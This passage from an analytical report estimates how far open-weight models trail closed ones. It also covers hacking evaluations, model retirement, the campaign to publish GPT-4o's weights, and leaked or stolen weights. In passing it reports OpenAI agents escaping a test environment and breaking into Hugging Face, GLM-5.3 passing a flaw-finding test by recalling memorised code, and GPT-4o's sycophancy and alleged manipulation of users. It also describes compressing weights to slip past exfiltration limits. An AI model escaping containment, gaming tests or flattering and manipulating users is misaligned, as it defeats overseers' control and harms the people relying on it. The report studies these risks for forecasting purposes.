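GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which explains its longer lag of almost seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking even at release. The institute can't tell whether models stall because they lack the skill for a particular step or because they lose track of a long plan. The cause matters for forecasts because a better tool for managing long tasks could fix the second problem without new training. The network had no defenders,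 no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the steps a model completes there overstate what it would achieve against a well-protected company.

Together, these results give the range of four to seven months. The institute had measured six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The low end has fallen by two months and the high end by three, though the newer range is based on only two open models.

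The institute also compared costs at the developers' advertised prices. A network attack that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models did not get equally far with those tokens, so V4 Pro was a worse value than its price suggests. An attacker could still make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

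A fairer comparison uses only the tasks that both models solved every time. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, or 2.5 times less. Roodman and Bye's average rate of price decline predicts almost the same drop over four months. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference over five months, which is far more than any average rate would predict. The institute ran the open models through other providers, so what it paid may differ. Still, a forecast that adds a wait for prices to fall after the lag would give too late a date in cases like these, because the open model was already cheaper when it arrived.

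### One model with five different lags

DeepSeek published V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, and several groups compared it with closed models soon afterwards.

| Measure | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| Short hacking tasks (UK AI Security Institute) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
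| Simulated network attack (UK AI Security Institute) | Below Sonnet 4.5 | About 7 months or more |
| Nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI) | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The weights were the same in every row, so the choice of tests explains most of the spread. On well-known public benchmarks, CAISI also found V4 Pro close to Opus 4.6. V4 Pro scored 90% against 91% on the GPQA Diamond science questions and 74% against 79% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The gap was wider on tests that V4 Pro's developers could not easily have prepared for. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen, the scores were 46% and 63%. CAISI is a US government body and was testing a Chinese model, but it committed to its list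 of benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes a biased selection less likely.

Developers can train for a public benchmark on purpose, by building practice tasks that resemble it, or by accident, when the answers are in the training data. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on code it had memorised in training. Irregular has seen closed models do this too. Memorised answers raise the scores of both open and closed models, so they distort the measured lag only if open models benefit more. Epoch AI thinks they probably do, because open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks.

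The comparison of 17 benchmarks also found a longer lag on private tests, almost twice the lag on public ones. But private tests may exaggerate the lag. Testers often protect their questions by running Chinese open models on the servers of outside companies that promise not to keep any data, and a badly configured server lowers the model's score. A few closed developers have also had some access to tests that count as private. The estimate of eight to ten months may therefore be somewhat too long, and four to six months is probably too short.

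Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones on long tasks than on short ones. Both models the UK AI Security Institute tested were further behind on the network attack than on the short tasks. Cloutier and colleagues had a similar experience at work, where they preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily use even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their combined tests. This was partly because Anthropic has built better software around Fable. But open models can lag on short tasks too. Epoch AI found they were about seven months behind in reasoning about photos of half-built furniture.

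The lag also varies by field. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability, but with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking.

### Weak testing and missing models

A test score shows how a model did in one set-up, and the model might do better in another. The UK AI Security Institute didn't tune its set-up to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower when it left out a short instruction, recommended by Z.ai, on how to lay out the answer. Users can keep making such improvements after release, so the true lag may be shorter than the measured one. Public benchmarks cause the opposite error, making the lag look shorter than it is.

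Estimates also leave out closed models that outsiders can't test. Epoch AI can only give an ECI to models with enough public results, and notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. A model that stays private for months before release makes the lag look shorter than it is. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate that Anthropic finished training Mythos around mid-February 2026, about 114 days before Fable 5 came out. Counting from the end of training would add four to seven months to the lag in these cases.

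Whether to add those months depends on how the lag figure will be used. A company that knows about an ability seven months before anyone else can use the time to prepare, but hospitals and banks can't. They can start preparing when they can use the model themselves, or when someone with access starts finding and fixing flaws for them. Selected organisations could start in April 2026, when Anthropic gave them Claude Mythos Preview, and everyone else could start in June, when Fable 5 was released publicly.

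### What an average misses after a jump

The estimates above include only levels that some open model has already reached, because the lag for any other level has no end date yet. Leaving out the unmatched levels distorts the average little when progress is steady, but after a large jump at the frontier, it excludes the cases that have taken longest.

Suppose closed models have reached five levels of some ability. Open models matched the first four after 4, 5, 5 and 6 months, but none has matched the fifth, which a closed model reached nine months ago. The average for the four matched levels is five months. The fifth will take at least nine, so the average for all five is at least 5.8 months, and this minimum rises every month until an open model matches the fifth level. Medical researchers similarly include patients who are still alive at the end of a survival study, because leaving them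 out would make the disease look deadlier than it is.

This happened with hacking in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's range of four to seven months is based on open models that had matched closed models released before the April jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The institute warned that the range doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

Kimi K3 gave a first indication of the lag in July. UK AISI / CAISI found that it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Open models had therefore gained six steps in about six weeks but were still more than eleven steps behind. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to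 run code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, but its results showed only that the lag behind the April models was longer than the time that had passed since April.

The previous jump gives a rough idea of how long such a gap can last. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek R1 passed its scores on several benchmarks in January 2025, a little over four months later. On the combined tests that Cloutier and colleagues used, R1 was still 12 points short, and an updated version closed the gap only in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. One earlier case can't support a forecast, but it shows that a new kind of ability can appear in open models within the usual lag, while full equality takes twice as long.

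### Choosing a figure for the question

Readers can use the ECI's lag of four to six months to estimate how far the best downloadable model trails closed ones on everyday questions. For work that differs from the well-known tests, such as a company's own software, CAISI's eight months is the safer assumption. Both figures describe general ability and could be badly wrong for a single dangerous skill.

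For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's separate results for short tasks and long attacks are more useful than its overall range. Open models could help with a short, well-defined task four or five months after closed ones, and could carry out a long attack alone after about seven. Epoch AI's later estimate of six to seven months is at the upper end of the institute's overall range. None of these estimates covers biology, and the institute says its findings don't carry over to other fields, so a forecast for biological misuse needs its own tests or a much wider margin of error.

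If a closed model first showed a new ability on December 1, 2026, the preparation window would close at the beginning of April 2027 with a four-month lag, in July with a seven-month lag and in October with a ten-month lag. Defenders should aim to finish their most urgent work by April, because several measures put the lag at four months or less. A developer or government that is counting on a long delay has less evidence to support it. If the new ability is a jump like the one in April 2026, open models may take even longer than ten months to match it, but the only evidence for that will be the months that pass without a match.

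## Tracking what developers do with models they retire

By the time a developer retires a closed model, open-weight models have usually caught up with it. But the developer still has the weights and could publish them years later. How much that would matter depends on how long models stay in service and what developers do with them afterwards.

### From launch to shutdown

Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on June 17, 2025, and launched its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, that November. In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed October 16 as the earliest possible shutdown date for 2.5 Pro. In September, Google instead limited the model to people who had already used it and said it would keep serving them until further notice. It gave that notice on November 2, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. Since December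 1, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so software that uses the old model's name still works but gets its responses from different weights.

Developers differ in how much notice they give before retiring a model. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised versions and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. Google announced on February 26, 2026 that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on March 9, less than four months after its launch.

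The table shows how long eight models were in service, from launch to the date the provider set for ending ordinary access. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the launch dates come from the models' technical names.

| Model | Launch | End of ordinary access | Service life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 14, 2023 | March 26, 2026 | 36 months |
| GPT-4o, first version | May 13, 2024 | October 23, 2026 | 29 months |
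| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 5, 2025 | June 1, 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 20 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | December 1, 2026 | 17 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |

Each of the four OpenAI models was in service for less time than the one before, though four models are too few to establish a trend. A model launched today will probably be in service for one to two years.

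"Retired" means that ordinary customers of one service have lost access, so one model can have several retirement dates. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but business customers could use it inside custom chatbots until April 3, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. Developers can still use two later versions through the API until January 14, 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists GPT-4.5's removal from the API in July 2025, but OpenAI kept the model in ChatGPT until June 2026. Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they sell, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown.

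DeepSeek V4 Pro, the open model closest to GPT-5 in CAISI's tests, was published in April 2026, more than seven months before GPT-5's shutdown date. Withdrawing GPT-5 does little to stop misuse, because anyone who wants that level of ability can download the DeepSeek model. It most hurts people whose work depends on GPT-5 itself.

### Why developers stop serving old models

Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the "cost and complexity" of keeping them public. Google cited capacity when it restricted Gemini 2.5. OpenAI has given reliability, declining use and a simpler choice for developers as reasons.

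A rarely used model is expensive per user because its weights have to stay loaded even when nobody is sending requests. Closed developers don't publish the size of their models, so take GLM-5.2 as an example. At 16 bits per weight, it fills 19 data-centre cards of 80 GB each. At $3 per card per hour, running one copy costs about $500,000 a year. A large developer can afford that for one model, but it would also have to maintain the software and safeguards for every old model, and the chips could be used to run a new one instead.

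When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*. Liberal.gr's Greek article *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων* puts that at about 800,000 people. The petition *Save GPT-4o* argues that the figure understates demand because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and free users could not choose GPT-4o. Both points are fair, but they don't change the economics much. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both GPT-4o and GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the 2025 GPT-5 models.

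### Weights kept in storage

Anthropic has made the clearest promise about what happens to retired models. In November 2025, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), it committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly or used widely inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". It has not said whether that means a hosted service or downloadable weights, which would have very different consequences for misuse.

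Anthropic's reasons for its policy on retired models include the interests of users and researchers and the possible welfare of the models. Before retiring a model, Anthropic holds a structured interview with it about its development and use. It first tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers were generally neutral about being retired but included a request for more support for users attached to particular models.

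Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users and later set up a blog for its writing. A developer can therefore keep an old model in use without giving up control of the weights.

None of the three companies' retirement schedules includes a promise to delete weights. Anthropic has promised to keep them, while the OpenAI and Google pages cover only access. In the forum post *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a developer asked OpenAI whether it stores or destroys retired weights. Deletion would rule out a later release or theft, but it would also end research on the model. OpenAI may not currently be allowed to delete GPT-4o's weights, because companies facing lawsuits in the United States generally have to preserve relevant evidence. It is safest to assume that a retired model's weights still exist.

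### Grok and the habit of publishing late

Elon Musk's company xAI has gone furthest in publishing its older models. It announced Grok-1 in November 2023 and released the weights in March 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial. The release contained the base model, before xAI trained it to hold conversations. In August 2025 xAI published Grok 2.5, which Musk described as its best model of the previous year, but the licence prohibited using it to train other models.

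Musk said at the time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, around February 2026. Its release remains unconfirmed, so a forecast should not count Grok 3 as an open-weight model without evidence of an official download. The two confirmed releases followed no fixed schedule, with the first coming about four months after the model's launch and the second after roughly a year.

In early 2025, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said the company had published previous models and was considering publishing more, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"*. That August it instead released gpt-oss, a new pair of models built for open release. A likely reason is that this kept "its most valuable IP under wraps", in the words of the headline of Goldman (2025), *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. Releasing an old flagship exposes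 whatever went into it, so building a new model lets a developer decide which methods to reveal.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

OpenAI's best-known experiment with delayed publication was GPT-2, a model that continued a piece of text. In February 2019, OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news. It published two intermediate sizes in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers who tested the models.

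In November OpenAI reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. But it also reported that readers found the model's text convincing and that extremist groups could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the text from the largest version, a rate the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

Staged release gave OpenAI nine months to learn from weaker versions before it published the strongest. But two researchers from Brown University trained and published their own full-size version in August, before that period ended. Staged release also works only if the smaller models show what the larger one will be able to do. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, so a period without problems after a small release is weak evidence that a much stronger model is safe.

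### The proposal to publish GPT-4o

The campaign to save GPT-4o began as a request to keep it in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed the model when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days, after complaints. When OpenAI announced a final removal for February 2026, some supporters started asking for the weights. *Save GPT-4o* proposed a non-commercial research licence. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, or at least to promise publicly not to delete it.

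On October 7, 2026, a supporter known as BlueBeba published the version of the idea that has since received the most attention. BlueBeba wants OpenAI to adopt an archive policy for retired models and publish GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. The proposal does not ask for the training data, the training process, internal tools or the methods used to refine the model. BlueBeba compares this to asking for the finished dish without the recipe. According to 量子位, OpenAI has not responded.

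The strongest argument for publishing GPT-4o's weights is their value to research. GPT-4o was one of the most widely used models ever, and scientists cannot repeat old experiments on a model that no longer runs. With the weights, they could also examine its internals to find out why it flattered people. Publishing the weights would guarantee that the model remained available, without OpenAI having to pay to serve it.

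Many supporters have more personal reasons. QbitAI cites a study of nearly 1,500 posts, which found that some people depended on GPT-4o for work and others saw it as a unique companion. Some autistic users relied on it to sort out their feelings and put thoughts into words. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* calls access to the model a matter of accessibility and cites Grok-1 and Grok 2.5 as precedents.

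Publishing the weights might not give these users what they miss. By October the petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures, while the February petition for its weights had 472. Few people could run such a model at home, so most would need a company to host it. A non-commercial licence would rule out most such services. Apache 2.0 would allow them, but it would also let anyone sell GPT-4o as a companion without having to keep OpenAI's protections.

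Those protections matter because GPT-4o's best-known fault, sycophancy, is closely related to what people liked about it. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with and flatter the user, and GPT-4o has the highest score for it of any OpenAI model, according to Liberal.gr. A critic quoted by VentureBeat argued that training on human ratings had made GPT-4o prone to mirroring emotions and reinforcing delusions. OpenAI was able to undo a bad update in April 2025, and that September users noticed that the company was sending emotional and sensitive conversations to a different model. It could not undo an update to a published copy or redirect that copy's conversations.

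Families began suing OpenAI over GPT-4o in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that the model manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. Publishing the model while those cases continue could add to the company's legal exposure, especially if a new user came to harm. It could also hurt OpenAI commercially, because even without the recipe, the weights would reveal the model's size and structure, including how one network handles text, images and sound. BlueBeba complains that OpenAI treats GPT-4o as too outdated to serve and too valuable to share. Both can be true, because serving an old model costs money and its design may still be useful to competitors.

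The July coalition argues that publication would be safe because OpenAI's August 2024 safety report rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. But the same report rated it a medium risk for persuasion, which is closer to the subject of the lawsuits. The report also predates the March 2025 version that the coalition wants published. The ratings are therefore better evidence that GPT-4o would not help hackers than that it would not harm its users.

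OpenAI could provide most of the research benefit without publishing the weights, by preserving them and letting approved researchers study them on its own servers. For ordinary users, the nearest equivalent is a paid service like the one Anthropic kept for Opus 3. The coalition's fallback request, a promise not to delete the model, is the easiest to justify because it costs little and gives nobody new access.

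### When an old model would still add risk

A simple subtraction gives a first estimate of how far behind an old frontier model would be on release:

time the public has had an equivalent = time from launch to publication − lag

If OpenAI published GPT-5 on its shutdown date, 16 months after launch, and publicly available models lagged it by eight months, the public would already have had an equivalent for about eight months. The same pattern holds in the other cases except Grok-1.

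| Model | Launch | Publication of weights | Open-weight models already out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | Llama 2 |
| Grok 2.5 | 2024 | August 2025 | DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss-120b |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | March 2025 | Not before December 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 |
| GPT-5, if published at shutdown | August 2025 | December 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 |

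Grok-1 was openly released only four months after its launch, but it had never been a frontier model. GPT-4o was behind on some tasks from the start. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Mar 2025)* reports that this version scored 45% on Aider Polyglot, a programming test, compared with 57% for an open-weight DeepSeek model released two months earlier. Publishing GPT-4o now would add little to what people can already do with text and code.

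The subtraction fails when a developer retires a model quickly. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026 and called it the company's most capable model. From December 15, requests for it will go to Gemini 4 Carbon. Argon will have been in service for nine weeks, about as long as the shortest lag measured. A rule that developers must publish every model when they retire it would make Google release Argon's weights while the model was still close to the frontier. The same problem would arise after a jump in ability that open models had not yet matched, however long the model had been in service.

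An old model can also have an unusual ability that general test scores miss. GPT-4o can speak, and OpenAI's 2024 safety report described rare cases in which it imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI limited the model to approved voices and added a separate system to stop it if it used any other. Published weights would come without that system. The added risk might be small because other voice-cloning tools already exist, but a programming score wouldn't measure it.

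Finally, an old model may resemble newer ones still in service. Attackers with its weights on their own machines could search unnoticed for ways around its safeguards, then try them on its successors. An archive policy should therefore set a retired model's publication date by testing it against current open-weight models, ability by ability, and by checking how much its successors still have in common with it.

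## Judging the risk of leaked, stolen and unofficial copies

A developer can lose control of a private model if someone with authorised access publishes the weights or an outsider steals them. Neither event follows a schedule, so forecasters have to estimate the probability of a leak rather than predict its date. In the confirmed cases so far, the number of people who had the file seems to have mattered a lot, and none of these cases made a frontier language model available to the general public.

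### How LLaMA got out

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers who applied, were approved case by case and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent link to the whole set, which let people download the files from one another instead of from a central server. Copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's public code page.

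Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process but defended its release strategy. It also sent takedown requests to sites where users had posted the model. On March 20, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) asked GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to remove one project. Meta's representative alleged that most of the project's forks (linked copies) also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects. Vice reported that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users against uploading the weights.

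By then people were adapting the model to ordinary equipment. *Runaway LLaMA* describes one user who ran the largest version on a single data-centre chip and another who ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. A software engineer turned the smaller model into a chatbot, which users prompted to produce hate speech. He said he had obtained his copy legitimately, so that case may not have involved the leak.

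Researchers at Stanford University built a model called Alpaca on top of LLaMA but withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, because the public was still largely shut out while every malicious actor could get the model. The Alpaca case supports his claim about the public, but his claim about malicious actors holds only for those with some technical skill. CyberScoop noted that adapting the model for harmful tasks took a fair amount of skill.

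LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests, and CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model then publicly available. But GPT-3 was from 2020, and OpenAI launched the much stronger GPT-4 eleven days after the leak. In July, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download. If Meta would have published Llama 2 anyway, the leak gave the public a model of this kind about four and a half months early.

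### Three other models that escaped

| Case | Who had the weights | How they got out | Speed of spread | Owner's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | The developer | Theft | Days | Announced the break-in |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Meta and approved researchers | Torrent posted on 4chan | Days | Sent takedown notices |
| Miqu, January 2024 | Mistral and early customers | A customer's employee | Days | Confirmed the leak |
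| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Microsoft | Microsoft published them | About a day | Withdrew the model |

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and making pictures. Thieves took its source code and image models days after the image service opened. Hobbyists then merged the stolen weights with those of other models, usually by averaging them, and shared the results under new names. Even if the company had found and deleted every exact copy, these merged models would have remained.

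An anonymous uploader posted a language model under the name Miqu, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only as a hosted service. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, explained within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. He didn't demand its removal, but suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it already had better models.

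Microsoft's researchers published WizardLM-2 themselves, so it was not a leak. They withdrew it about a day later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the model, and they soon reposted it. Microsoft had released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so it had no obvious legal ground for removing those copies. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model, likewise stayed online after its original page disappeared.

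### Leaks of software and access

Some incidents reported as AI leaks involve no model weights. In March 2026, a packaging error led Anthropic to publish about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming agent, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Users quickly made about a thousand copies on GitHub. The code sends requests to Claude and manages its work, but it can't produce Claude's answers by itself. Rivals could study it to build better software around an open-weight model, which might improve that model's results on long tasks. For a forecast, the leak counts as a possible boost to existing open models, not as a release of Claude's weights.

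In other cases, outsiders can use a private model on its owner's servers. In 2025, an xAI employee posted a private access key online that gave access to at least 60 of the company's private or specially adapted models, including unreleased versions of Grok. A security company warned the employee on March 2, but the key still worked on April 30, as KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports. A developer can end such access by cancelling the key.

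Fortune (2026) reported that unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when Anthropic was offering it only to selected organisations. Lindner, whom Fortune interviewed, concluded that if a random online group could get in, China must already have done so. That is a guess about a more capable attacker, and the unauthorised users' success is weak evidence for it. The incident does show that restricting a model to approved customers may fail even when its weights have not leaked.

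### The closest cases in 2026

Searches of public reports found no confirmed theft of a finished frontier model's weights in 2026. A theft could still have happened, since a developer might not notice one or might not disclose it.

The closest confirmed case involved Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. In early October, intruders misused the company's internal credentials, and later that month they reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. Fireworks first reported no sign that anyone had reached customers' models or datasets. About a month later it corrected this, disclosing that the intruders had gained access to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*,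 specifies that the incomplete models were unfinished weights.

The intruders were probably looking for something other than model weights. In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) links the attack to a financially motivated group and to a wider criminal trade in stolen access to models. In *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, 杨 (2026) says the attackers wanted access tokens to resell. Unfinished weights from a few customers would add little to what the public can do, particularly if those customers were adapting open-weight models. But the case shows that a host can lose its customers' weights and take weeks to find out.

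An anonymous uploader posted files described as an unfinished copy of Anthropic's next model in the class of Mythos, but this claim remains unverified. The uploader cites three kinds of evidence: a codename that appeared in the leaked Claude Code, a design that fits expectations for such a model, and files that are consistent with one another. Anyone who had read the leaked code could have borrowed the codename, and a program can fill correctly formatted files with meaningless numbers. The claim would be convincing if the model ran and could do things that no open model can.

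Even if the files are real, few people could use them. The full set is supposed to take up 7.72 TB, which would fill the memory of about 240 gaming graphics cards with 32 GB each. The uploader says the model has had only the first stage of training, so it would continue text but not reliably follow instructions. The page recorded 5,846 downloads in a month, but it listed only the first of 772 parts. The uploader said the rest were still to come, so the count doesn't show that anyone had a complete model.

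### Why some weights leak

LLaMA and Miqu got out after their developers had shared the weights with outsiders. If each of n recipients independently has a small probability p of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each recipient of a model's weights has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 10 recipients and about 92% with 500. A developer can choose trustworthy recipients and still expect a leak if there are enough of them. Letting researchers use the model on the developer's own servers avoids most of this risk, though they may then be unable to examine or change the weights.

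Partners that host models give thieves more places to look and may let one company's security problems spread to another. In the Fireworks case, the attackers obtained an access key that belonged to the coding company Cursor. The key led to stored data containing more credentials, and an attacker eventually placed a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, without needing to breach Anthropic. The extension stayed there for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*.

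Leaks are more tempting when they are hard to trace. If every recipient gets an identical file, no one can tell from a leaked copy who leaked it. Mensch said that the Miqu file carried a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights, and Mistral knew within days which kind of customer the leak had come from. The watermark may have helped, though Mensch did not say so. A separate mark for each recipient could discourage leaks and help the developer decide whom to cut off, but it can't bring back a leaked file.

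### What the security levels mean

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND, sets out five security levels for judging how well a developer protects its model weights. Each level describes the strongest kind of attacker that the developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers that the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets |
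| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND warned that adequately protecting much more capable models would require large investments, starting immediately. It advised developers to keep fewer copies of their models, give fewer people access to them and harden the software staff use to work with them. No company could achieve the highest level of protection alone at the time.

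Two developers have since published security targets. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4, meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. It required two people to approve access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Anthropic excluded the most sophisticated state attackers and some insiders from this goal. Google DeepMind published a policy in 2025 that recommended a RAND security level, from SL2 to SL4, for each dangerous ability. Both statements are more than a year old and describe only targets, so they don't establish how well either company would withstand an attack now.

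Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of a model because its weights are large. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers could get around this by compressing the weights before sending them out. If a thief can send out 10 GB a day unnoticed, copying a model the size of GLM-5.2 takes about 150 days at 16 bits per weight but only about 37 at 4 bits. A developer that sets its limit by the size of the original file may therefore have much less time to detect a theft than it expects.

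In July 2026 Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* described AI companies' cybersecurity as "lacking, to put it mildly". It also described a newer danger, that an insider could get one of the company's own AI agents to hand over its weights. OpenAI's agents had just escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. That incident didn't involve the theft of OpenAI's weights, but it gives reason to doubt that companies can contain their agents.

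### Whether developers guard old weights less well

Developers have a reason to guard old weights less carefully, because their policies tie protection to what a model can do. When Anthropic tightened security for Opus 4, it released the less capable Sonnet 4 under its lower standard. A model that predates the stricter rules may stay under the lower standard for years. More copies of it may also remain on partners' servers and in backups. But retiring a model could improve security, because the developer can then remove it from most machines and keep a few copies offline.

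There is little direct evidence that models become more likely to leak as they age, and four cases are too few to establish it. Miqu supports the worry, because Mensch said Mistral had distributed the old model "quite openly". But LLaMA was only a week old when it leaked, and NovelAI's leak came when its image service had barely opened.

Old weights are also less attractive to steal. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that thieves wouldn't make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because they lack the chips and the scale to match the developer's prices. He makes an exception for a model that nobody could previously use and offers unusually good value. A retired model will rarely meet both conditions. A government might still want one for private use, or to look for weaknesses that its successors share.

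A leak is more likely to change a forecast the longer a model goes unmatched. If the yearly chance of a leak is a constant h, the chance within m months is 1 − (1 − h)^(m/12). Nobody has measured h, but if it were 5%, the chance of a leak during a seven-month wait for an open-weight model to catch up would be only 3%. If a developer withheld a model for three years and nobody matched it, the chance would rise to 14%. So for most models, an open rival is likely to arrive before a leak does. Leaks deserve more weight after a large jump in ability, when an equivalent takes longer to arrive and the model is more worth stealing.

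### Why takedowns rarely remove a model

A takedown removes only what its recipient controls. GitHub could remove 403 projects because it controlled the servers they were on. A torrent divides the file into pieces, and each person who downloads them can also send them to others, so no single party controls every copy. Removing a link makes the file harder to find, but people who already have the link can still share it. The download stops working only when the remaining sharers no longer have a complete set of pieces between them.

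The formula for leaks also gives the chance that a copy stays available. If each of 100 people with a complete copy has a 5% chance of still sharing it after a year, the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. With only 10 people, it falls to 40%. This assumes that they decide independently. But many may lose interest together when a better model comes out, so an obsolete model can disappear from the network even without a takedown.

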